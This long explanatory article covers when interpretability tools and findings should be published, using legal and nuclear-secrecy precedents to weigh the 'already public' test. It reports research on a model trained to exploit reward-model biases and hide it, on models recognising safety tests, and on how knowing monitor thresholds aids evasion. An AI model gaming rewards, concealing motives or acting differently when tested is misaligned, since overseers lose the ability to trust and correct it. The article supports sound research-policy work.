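# Tiered disclosure of AI model internals research and the "already public" test

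## What interpretability research produces and why some of it is held back

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying the numbers inside the model rather than the text it writes. They release methods, code, trained tools and findings. Some of these could help someone misuse a model, so researchers have to decide whether to publish them, share them with a few people, or keep them private. A common reason for publishing is that the same information is already public, so withholding it would have drawbacks and protect nobody. Whether this prior-publication test gives the right answer depends largely on what researchers are releasing and who could actually have obtained it before.

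At the end of 2024, Goodfire, a San Francisco company that builds interpretability tools, had to decide whether to hold back some of its work. It had trained sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models, which are language models that anyone can download. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal state into "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept, and a user can turn a feature up or down to change what the model writes. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include "dead" features, which never respond to anything, so the share removed as harmful is smaller. The harmful features mostly involved graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the autoencoders had picked up from the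 chat logs used to train them.

Goodfire argued that the models were too weak for the tools to matter much, not that the material was already public. McGrath and colleagues did not believe that releasing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the leading open models of the day would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion. They also offered the unfiltered version to safety researchers who asked for it. In January 2025, Goodfire put the trained files online (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). On the download page for the Llama 3.1 8B SAE, the company notes that it removed "toxic features" first.

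Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and a person with some computing power and many chat logs can train a sparse autoencoder on it without filtering anything out. This filter can therefore stop only people who would use a ready-made tool but would not build their own. That may well be most people, and it may be reason enough for the filter, but the case for it depends heavily on which users one has in mind.

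### Weights, activations and the tools that read them

A language model is a very long calculation. Training sets its weights, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed. When a user types a question, the model turns the words into lists of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers, and turns the result back into words. The intermediate lists are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, because they carry information about what the model is doing but nobody can read them just by looking.

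A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a single property. To build a probe for French, for instance, they collect activations from texts labeled as French or not French, fit the classifier, and then run it on new texts to detect whether they are in French.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no question in advance. Language models represent more concepts than a layer has numbers, so that each single number takes part in many unrelated concepts, and the SAE is an attempt to pull these apart. In the version that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe, an encoder converts the activation $\phi(x)$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero for any given word, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

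$$\hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, and $b_d$ is a constant. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while keeping the number of active features small. Afterwards a person, or more often another language model, labels features based on the texts that activate them most strongly.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output in a chosen direction. It can come from an SAE feature or from subtracting one activation from another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used one to change a rhyme. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was on course to end a couplet with "rabbit", but with the vector added, its most common endings became "mouse"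 and "house". The steering worked about half the time.

Steering also makes a model's answers less accurate. McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the model talked like a pirate and got most of the facts right. At 1, many facts were wrong, and at 1.4, all of them were. Someone who steers a model onto a harmful subject might likewise get less accurate information, though one question about a galaxy is weak evidence for that.

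All these tools need access to the inside of the model, so it matters a great deal whether the model is open-weight. Customers of a closed model such as Claude can only send text and get text back. They cannot read its activations or add vectors to them. Anyone can do both with an open-weight model, and the developer can never recall the files. A steering vector for Llama therefore works on every copy of that model, while one for Claude is useless to almost everybody outside Anthropic. Academics need the same access to check a published result or build on it, so releasing tools for open-weight models helps outside researchers the most but also makes misuse easiest.

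### Five kinds of output

Interpretability researchers can release five kinds of output: general methods and code, trained tools for a specific model, findings about how a model's safety training works, hazardous content extracted from a model, and details of which internal signals a developer monitors. These differ in who could misuse them and who loses out when researchers withhold them.

General methods and code work on many models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), for example, comes with steering code but no new model or dataset. Anyone misusing such code needs an open-weight model, hardware to run it on, and enough skill to choose a target and judge the result. The likely misusers are therefore technically skilled people who want behaviour that a developer has trained out. A company could also use a new method to build a stronger model, which is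 a separate concern with its own history. Most of the field benefits from open methods because researchers need to see a method to check or improve it.

A trained tool for a named model saves the user most of that work. They can download a finished SAE, search the labels, and find a feature. This takes little skill, which helps explain why Goodfire published how it trained its SAEs but filtered their contents. The same convenience helps honest users. In April 2025 the company released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* includes databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. The company said it added them because most independent researchers would struggle to run such a large model.

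A replacement for a filtered tool would match the original less closely than one might expect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on the same models, changing only the random starting point. For Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of the fifty most important features reappeared in another run, and in some other models fewer than one in ten did. Anyone who trained a substitute for Goodfire's SAE on similar chat logs would probably find features for violent or criminal text, but these would not be Goodfire's features and would have to be labeled from scratch. That would be a real obstacle for a casual user but would only slightly hinder a determined engineer.

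Findings about safety training describe the internal workings behind a model's good behaviour. The standard example is research on how chat models refuse harmful requests. Such a finding may be short enough to state in a sentence, in which case restricting files or downloads cannot contain it. It can show people who want to remove an open-weight model's safeguards what to target, but it also shows developers where their training is fragile.

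The balance between the benefits and risks of publishing looks better for a closed model. Anthropic used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, to look for signs that Claude was treating safety tests as tests. Such signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote that it thought it was being tested. Outsiders can do little with this finding because they cannot steer Claude. Evaluators badly need it, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

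Hazardous content read out of a model is information that a tool extracts from the model's internals as readable text. NLAs make this easier. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that researchers had planted. Documents about an invented Oxford study had taught the model that the system scoring its answers had 52 biases. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. Most of the biases were silly, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, but a few were harmful, such as disfavoring referrals to a doctor. Some NLA descriptions named the Oxford study outright. According to Anthropic,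 an AI agent with no access to the training data worked out the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read NLA descriptions, and in less than 3% when it could not.

An NLA might similarly bring out some of the knowledge of a model that has learned dangerous biology and also learned not to talk about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions are usually right about the theme but often wrong about the specifics, which limits the risk because a dangerous procedure depends on its specifics. Better tools would weaken that limit. In any case, auditors who find such text can publish the tool, or the fact that they found something, and withhold the text. This is the easiest kind of output to withhold because hardly anyone except another auditor needs to read it.

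A developer that monitors activations for signs of misuse or deception has chosen which signals, layers and thresholds to use. Someone trying to evade the monitor would want to know these details, and a later model could conceivably learn them if a description ended up in its training text. Outside evaluators and regulators also have an interest in them, since without any details they must take the developer's word that the monitor works.

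Public statements tend to be general. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath mentions that the company filters the inputs and outputs of its service, but doesn't describe the filters. Anthropic discloses that it used NLAs in safety audits of two Claude models before release, and that they are too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Knowing that a check exists helps someone evade it far less than knowing its threshold would, so a developer can usually disclose the check and withhold the threshold.

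### The publishing debate of 2022 and 2023

Before most of these tools existed, researchers were already arguing about whether to publish interpretability work, but they had a different concern. They worried that a better understanding of AI models might advance capabilities (what a model can do) faster than alignment (getting it to do what people intend), helping companies build more powerful models before anybody knew how to make them safe.

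Conjecture, an alignment start-up, made non-disclosure its default in 2022. Staff could still publish, but only after a deliberate decision, and the company planned to ask outside alignment researchers for their opinion on each piece of work. Conjecture reasoned that nobody can take information back once it has spread, and that serious alignment work was almost certain to produce ideas that would also make models more capable.

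Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, argued in April 2023 that there is no general answer to whether interpretability research should be published. The decision should depend on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended first showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing the rest widely. They qualified this advice by saying that tools that reveal more are likely to be more useful for both purposes, so the field might haveSeemed harmless only because its tools were not yet good. A few decisions would also probably account for most of the impact, so a researcher who had published five times without incident could infer little about the risk of publishing a sixth.

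A December 2022 paper nicknamed Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, helped prompt them. It proposed a replacement for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, while the replacement scales better and so can handle longer texts. Its designers credited interpretability research at Anthropic on "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. A second architecture, Hyena, built on H3, and its designers credited the same line of work. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats the pair as the first real example of a previously theoretical danger, but expresses doubt that either would bring advanced AI much closer.

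Commenters on that post disagreed about what the example proves. One said that earlier papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as they knew none had improved a leading model or kept its advantage as models grew, so H3 should change few minds. The same commenter added that so few advances of any kind last that each case is weak evidence, and that one that did last could have a very large effect. Another pointed out that interpretability had produced just as few lasting gains for alignment, which makes its poor record on capabilities less reassuring.

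In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, supported interpretability research but worried about what would happen if it succeeded. He guessed that in 2023 the field was nowhere near insights that would make AI much more capable. He also thought it was important for the field to grow, and that secrecy would hold it back. But if researchers came to understand models well enough to make a strategic difference, he expected them to stumble on serious capability improvements before their understanding was good enough to save anyone, and they would then have to work in private. He would have liked a network across organisations whose members shared results freely and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

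The best reply to Soares is that the harm from secrecy depends on how interpretability advances. A small group can keep a few large insights secret without losing too much, but if the tools improve as software does, through thousands of users who complain, fix and adjust, secrecy takes away most of what would make them good. The commenter who made this point would accept AI progress six months faster if it meant everybody could look inside their models. Neither view had much direct evidence behind it, since Soares's depends on a success that had not yet happened and the reply depends on an analogy with cars, guns and programming libraries. Interpretability releases since then look much more like software than like a few large insights.

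Hardly anyone in this exchange was thinking of a criminal with a downloaded model, but researchers now apply the prior-publication test mainly to misuse. An idea speeds up AI development when it is new to the few companies that build the strongest models. Those companies follow the literature closely, so publishing the idea a second time changes very little. People who might misuse a model are far more numerous, and many of them do not read research papers, so a clearer account or a finished tool can reach someone the original did not.

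### What laboratories release now

Google DeepMind has released the largest sets of tools. *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduced a collection of SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Google described their purpose as helping researchers build more understandable and reliable AI systems. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a chat version. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and about 262,000 features, and SAEs at four chosen depths have up to a million. The package also includes transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate what one part of a layer computes. Researchers use them to trace how a model gets from a question to an answer.

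By then the team had already deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs, but it hoped the tools would still be useful to the community. Google suggests using them to study hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Goodfire removed harmful features, but Google's announcement does not describe any similar removal.

Goodfire's reason for not worrying more was that the Llama models were weak, which has to be rechecked with every new model. Its next large release came within four months, when *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented SAEs for DeepSeek R1. R1 is nearly ten times the size of the larger Llama, and these were the first public tools of this type for any model that large. Goodfire has also moved into tools for building models. MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) reported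 the April 2026 launch of Silico, which lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training.

Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, released the training code for its NLAs in May 2026, along with trained NLAs for several open-weight models. A comment under instagraham's Hacker News post *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists these models as Qwen 2.5 7B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic wanted to support further development and give other researchers hands-on experience. Visitors to Neuronpedia, a public interpretability website, can try the NLAs in a browser, and the site invites people to train and submit their own (Neuronpedia, 2026). It also has a circuit tracer, which follows a model's computation from one feature to the next.

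Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained NLAs for three Claude models, but the announced release does not include them. Anthropic gives no reason, but one may be that the two halves of an NLA start out as copies of the model they read, so releasing an NLA for Claude would mean releasing altered copies of much of Claude. For a closed model, releasing the second kind of output can therefore come close to releasing the weights, while the method behind it can be published without that risk.

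### How authors answer the safeguards question

Academic authors face a more formal version of the decision. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors state on a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Nine papers from 2026 on interpretability and steering all have the answer "N/A", but for different reasons. Nine papers are too few to represent the whole field.

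Several papers point to how little they release. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) releases no data or models, *ScopeSAE* (2026) releases only research code, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* releases steering code that runs on existing models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that it tests the reliability of an existing method. Others offer barely any argument. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) just states that it poses no such risks, and *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) says the topic "seems unrelated". Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) say in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* only that their model "is not high risk of misuse".

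An author can answer "N/A" without being careless. The question's examples are models and datasets, so an author whose contribution is a method or a finding can reasonably conclude that the question doesn't apply. But the guidelines define "N/A" as meaning that the paper poses no such risks, so an author who means "I am not releasing a model" is recorded as having judged the work safe.

Zhang and Wang did release trained SAEs. They justify this by the small to medium size of the models and the absence of any "demonstrated dual-use risk", meaning potential for harmful as well as good use. However, a risk can also be undemonstrated because nobody has looked for it. Goodfire, by contrast, had removed features from an SAE for a model of 8 billion parameters. The two decisions are compatible if the SAEs contain different features, since Goodfire trained its SAE on real chat logs and traced the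 harmful features to them.

Only *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a study of how steering affects models, openly relies on prior publication to justify disclosure. It states that it releases no new models or scraped datasets, that everything it studied is already publicly available, and that it limits harmful examples to those needed for the safety findings. This justification covers the materials used in the study but not its analysis of steering, which was new.

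## What it takes for information to be public

The steering study that relied on prior publication stated that everything it had studied was already publicly available. A statement like this can be true in one sense and false in another, because people use "public" for information that meets any of five conditions:

1. People can obtain it lawfully, without stealing it or breaking an agreement.
2. They can find it, even if nobody has told them where to look.
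3. They can understand it well enough to apply it and to notice mistakes.
4. It is in a usable form, such as working code or a trained file, and not just a description of one.
5. It is complete, with nothing missing that the task requires.

Information is fully public only if it meets all five conditions, and whether it does depends on the person and the task. A page of equations may be enough for an engineer to build a tool but useless to someone who has never trained a model. A person's public pool is everything they could already obtain without a particular release.

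If a developer's weights are circulating on file-sharing sites, they are already available to the people most likely to misuse them, who will not be deterred by the fact that the file was leaked. Honest researchers and companies still cannot use them. An official release of the same weights would therefore mostly benefit honest users, although it would also confirm that the file is genuine and make it easier to find.

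For a competent engineer, the harmful features that Goodfire filtered out of its sparse autoencoder met the first three conditions but not the fourth, because only the method for producing them was public.

### Findings that hold for one model

Interpretability papers can fail the fifth condition even when nobody meant to withhold anything. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce, on open models, a published finding about how a language model plans a rhyme. According to the original, the model represents the planned rhyme word at the line break, before it writes the next line. Intervening on the open models produced a curve of the same shape, but no probe recovered the planned word at the line break. Part of the difficulty was that the original finding, though lawful to read, easy to find and clear enough to understand, was incomplete. The original gave no steering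 strengths or baseline probabilities, and its figures were interactive rather than numeric, so anyone repeating the work had to guess the settings.

A result on a small open model may also be incomplete for someone interested in a large one. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether internal states from one model could be passed to another, using models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The end-to-end test found no effect for either pair in which a Mistral model received the states, for reasons that remain unclear, and the findings have not been tested on the largest commercial models. Suppose such a finding were sensitive. The paper might meet all five conditions for a person with the same 7-billion-parameter model, but it would be only a promising guess for someone with a model ten times that size. A second paper confirming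 the result at the larger size would give that person new information, even if it used the same method.

How much it would add depends on how well findings carry over between models, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal representations of different models on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The models scored 0.875 in the layers before they settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper therefore predicts that findings about how models process their input will generalise, and that findings about late-layer reasoning mostly will not. It also notes that most existing work used models with an older form of attention, and may not transfer to the newer form now spreading in deployed models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) tested the transfer of three tools over 110 pairs of models with up to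 72 billion parameters. It cites a more optimistic result from Agarwal, in which steering across architectures succeeded for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters.

Even if a finding has held in many models, it may not hold in the next one. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the models available for study exist because of particular commercial and research interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. An author who says that a finding is already public should therefore say for which model.

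### Two opposite answers in American law

American law has long had to define what counts as public, and it does so in opposite ways for exports and official secrets.

The Export Administration Regulations restrict sending some technology and software abroad. Under section 734.7 of title 15 of the federal code (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), they do not apply to unclassified technology or software once someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Making it available in an open library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. So is sending a manuscript to a journal's reviewers, provided the author intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it. Nobody has to show that an ordinary reader could find or understand the material.

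The exemption applied even if the author published without permission. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave the example of a researcher whose Department of Energy grant required clearance before publication. If the researcher published without clearance, the export rules still did not apply, though the researcher might be punished under other laws.

As an exception, software or technology for producing certain firearms stays under export control, even on a public website, if it is in an electronic format "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool", a 3D printer or similar equipment. A written explanation of how to make the same part can still count as published. The drafters evidently distinguished a file someone can run from a text with the same content, and that distinction is the fourth condition. A trained steering vector differs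 from a paper explaining how to compute one in much the same way.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs official secrets (text in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*). The director of the government's Information Security Oversight Office confirmed in the office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still sets the rules for classification. Under section 1.1(c), a secret is not "declassified automatically" when somebody leaks it or similar information without permission. Officials must keep treating it as secret even if a newspaper prints it in full.

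Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that would itself qualify for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Once the government has properly released information, an agency can reclassify it only if, among other conditions, the agency can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it, which is usually impossible for anything on the internet.

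The two sets of rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. Exporters need to know in advance whether they need a licence, and they can check whether information has been published. The classification order governs people who know the secrets, and an official who repeats a leak also confirms it. Similarly, readers may doubt an anonymous post claiming that a certain method works on a closed model, but they will not doubt the same claim from the model's developer.

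The prior-publication test, as researchers usually apply it, is close to the export rule. It is quick and fairly predictable, which helps when an author has to decide on many outputs. But it mostly checks for lawful access, and the firearms and compilation clauses exist because lawful access was not enough. Researchers who are deciding voluntarily do not need a rule that a court could enforce, so they can consider the other conditions too.

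### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court considered scattered public information in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). The case began in 1978, when the Reporters Committee and CBS reporter Robert Schakne asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers whose company, Medico Industries, had alleged ties to organised crime. *Out of sight, out of bounds* (The News Media & The Law, 2009) recounts that the FBI released each brother's rap sheet after he died but withheld that of Charles Medico, the last survivor. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions. Much of this was public at the local level, but anyone compiling the whole list would have had to visit courthouses and sheriffs' offices in several counties.

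The Court sided with the FBI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) explains that the justices regarded rap sheets as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information" and recognised a privacy interest in keeping them practically obscure. They also observed that if the information had been freely available, nobody would have needed a freedom of information request to get it. Practically obscure information fails the second condition, and to some extent the fifth, because each record is open to anyone but hardly anyone will collect them all.

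Journalists disliked the decision because arrests are government acts, and a list of them can show the public how the government behaves. Later courts made the principle stricter. One man asked for documents he had already obtained through an earlier request, and an appeals court turned him down because he could not show that they were still freely available in a permanent public record. Taken this far, practical obscurity lets an agency withhold almost anything that is inconvenient to find, and a laboratory could use the same argument to avoid scrutiny.

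The obstacles to finding information have also shrunk. The Society of American Archivists' *practical obscurity* lists travel, the passage of time and the limits of indexing, all of which matter less once records are online. Ardia's *Privacy and Court Records* describes the obscurity of court files as rapidly disappearing. Interpretability research has mostly been online from the start, so travel was never an obstacle. The remaining difficulty is knowing which of many papers, repositories and forum posts matter. AI agents that can find and assemble scattered material are reducing that difficulty too, so a judgment that something is obscure should include the date it was made.

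The case concerned one man's privacy, so it is weak evidence of how much harm a compilation of technical material might do. The Court also ruled that a requester's identity has no bearing on a request, which the Justice Department summed up as "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". Researchers are not bound by that rule and can give a compilation to an auditor while refusing it to everyone else.

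### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 a nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing of weapons work could design a credible atomic bomb using only public sources. "Nth country" was the term for whichever nation might be next to acquire the bomb.

According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates in physics when they began the experiment half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. They could read anything unclassified. They could also request computing help or the results of hypothetical tests, but only in writing, through a committee. They were told to assume that any material could be made into any shape, which removed the problems of procurement and manufacture.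 The laboratory had expected the project to last a year, but it took about two and a half years and three person-years of work.

Their final design was detailed enough for a machine shop to build, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. Dobson recalled being told afterwards that it would have produced an explosion on the order of the one at Hiroshima. According to the 1967 report, however, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design with computer codes that the team did not have disagreed with some of its numbers and thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The State Department still described the design as workable, and the broad conclusion has stood that the public literature held enough to design a bomb for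 people who could select from it and fill in what was missing.

Few people could have done this. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s had not known. So although "it was all in the library", the information did not meet the third and fifth conditions for most readers.

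The Department of Energy seems to agree. In its released versions of the reports, it has blacked out the entries for the open publications the team consulted, even though all of them were unclassified. A list of the ones that mattered would save a newcomer much of the search, and the department still withholds it nearly sixty years later.

The laboratory also worried that the team might learn from a colleague's raised eyebrows that they were on the right track, which is partly why it restricted them to written questions. Dobson and Selden recorded chance remarks by staff that might count as leaks, and noted that the same remarks would have meant nothing from people who knew nothing about weapons.

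The experiment is limited as evidence about AI. It used one hand-picked team with no comparison group, and it deliberately left out the hardest part of making a bomb, obtaining the nuclear material. Open-weight models present no such barrier because anyone can download them for free. Feedback is also much faster, since someone altering a model can run it to see whether the change worked, while Dobson and Selden learned whether their design would work only after their final briefing. An assembled account could therefore take an AI user much closer to a working result than a bomb design would take a small country. The figure of three person-years does not indicate how much work would be needed today, because the team had no search engines or AI agents.

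### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin had to decide whether a compilation of public sources was itself public. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said everything in it came from unclassified sources. The government asked the court to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it.

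The magazine argued that the information was "readily available to any diligent seeker". The government replied that it could restrict even public information if someone had combined it into something dangerous. In March, Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in the public literature. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to tell the relevant ones from the irrelevant and to ask the right questions. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many scientists, so the article would not let anybody build one in a basement, but it might help a medium-sized country move faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

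That phrase describes a kind of harm that the prior-publication test easily misses. A compilation can save its reader months of failed attempts without containing any new facts. In interpretability, much of what saves time is mundane detail, such as which layer to use, how strongly to steer, and which approaches do not work. The poetry result was hard to reproduce because some of these details were missing.

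The defendants came back to court in June 1979 with better evidence. The government had declassified two secret reports by mistake, and they had been available to the public for several years in a library at Los Alamos. Both sides accepted that one of them revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Warren nevertheless ruled that month that the reports had never entered the "public domain". Staff had removed them as soon as they discovered the error, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had obtained the information. He thought the newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the concepts were too vague and speculative to compare with a detailed and accurate account.

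Warren's reasoning was stronger for the articles than for the library reports. A vague hint among many wrong ones is incomplete, and a reader cannot tell that it is right. But the reports had been complete and open to any visitor, and Warren admitted he could not say whether anyone had found them. Calling them "not public" was a legal conclusion that did not make the secret any safer.

The injunction against Morland's article did not keep the secret either. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that gave the secret away. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then revealed the secret in another letter, which one newspaper printed and others threatened to print. The government dropped the case, an appeals court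 vacated the injunction, and the article came out in November 1979. The lawsuit had probably made the material more useful, because the government had the physicist Hans Bethe swear that the article described the essential design of hydrogen bombs. A researcher who publicizes a decision to withhold a result may have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The case does not settle the central question about marginal harm, because it ended before an appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, and the rulings don't measure what the article gave a reader beyond what was in the library. Warren also relied heavily on the scale of the danger. He thought that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. Very few interpretability releases could justify that comparison. He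 saw no reason why the public needed technical details of bomb construction to debate nuclear policy, whereas other researchers often need technical details to check a claim about a model's internals.

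## The argument from prior publication, premise by premise

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by virologists at the University of Alberta who had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories, and critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox. A committee at the publisher considered the risk and unanimously supported publication. In a statement quoted in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the committee mentioned the possible benefits for vaccines and said that the work relied on known methods and provided no new information that would specifically help readers make smallpox.

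That second reason is the prior-publication test. Written out in full, the argument behind it is:

1. The same information is already public.
2. The people who would misuse it already have it, or could easily get it.
3. Releasing it again adds nothing they can use.
4. Only added harm counts against a release.
5. Therefore the release is harmless.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. Authors usually state only that the information is public, which is the easiest premise to check, and leave readers to supply the other three.

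### The same information is already public

This premise is clearly true of an exact copy. Mirroring a file that anyone can download, or quoting an equation from a textbook, does not change what is available, and a sceptic can confirm this by following a link.

Most releases are not copies, though. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public information to map the fibre-optic network of the United States and identify its choke points. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) gives his work as an example of general information that is useful for research but can also reveal unknown vulnerabilities. Like Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, Gorman's map was new even though its sources were public.

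A defender of the test can answer that nearly all research combines things people already know, so a test that treated every new combination as unpublished would permit almost nothing. That is fair, but it makes "the same" a matter of degree, which depends on how much work it took to get from the public parts to the new whole. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare this to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous. The hardest piece may be practical know-how rather than an experimental result. In interpretability, it could be a set of working values for a steering method whose equation has been public for years.

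### The people who would misuse it already have it

The best example supporting this premise comes from locksmithing. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key that opens every door. Locksmiths sent him angry emails, but according to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, both they and criminals had known the method for decades. Tenants and building managers had not known, so secrecy mainly kept the potential victims ignorant. They could do little with the knowledge, however. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that Blaze saw no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys.

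Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, put this kind of case into a general model. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, began with two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. Swire's solution was to ask how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders:

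| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

The location of a minefield belongs with military secrets because disclosing it would help the enemy a great deal, and outsiders could do little to improve the minefield. A flaw in open-source software is different because many programmers can help to fix it. Where disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders, defenders have reason to share the information among themselves without publishing it. The prior-publication test applies the public-domain case, in which everyone who matters already has the information, so disclosing it changes little for anybody.

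Swire also discussed "the enlargement of the public domain in a world of search engines". If a search turns up in seconds what used to take weeks to find, hiding it again protects very little. But search engines also make new releases easier to find, so something posted today reaches many people who would never have looked for it in a library.

Another point in Swire's model supports the premise for open-weight models. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and easily, learning from each attempt. Someone who has downloaded a model can probe it as often as they like without anybody noticing. A patient and competent attacker could therefore discover much of what an interpretability paper reports about such a model, although this is not true of a closed model.

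Swire compared the open-source view to the theory that stock prices already reflect all information, public or not. The open-source view similarly assumes that attackers already know about every flaw. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that this was the wrong comparison. He described three markets for information: a public one, a restricted one in which organisations share under controls, and an underground one. Information clearly moves more easily in the public market than in the restricted one, but outsiders don't know how well the underground market works. Shostack also thought that estimating how much attackers learn from each attack was harder than Swire allowed, and warned that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions.

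Shostack suggested that attackers might need only enough information, not all of it. Swire replied in the comments that, if so, attackers are closer to already having what they need, which is one less reason to withhold information. He agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn. The premise therefore depends on a guess about what attackers know, since they do not publish it.

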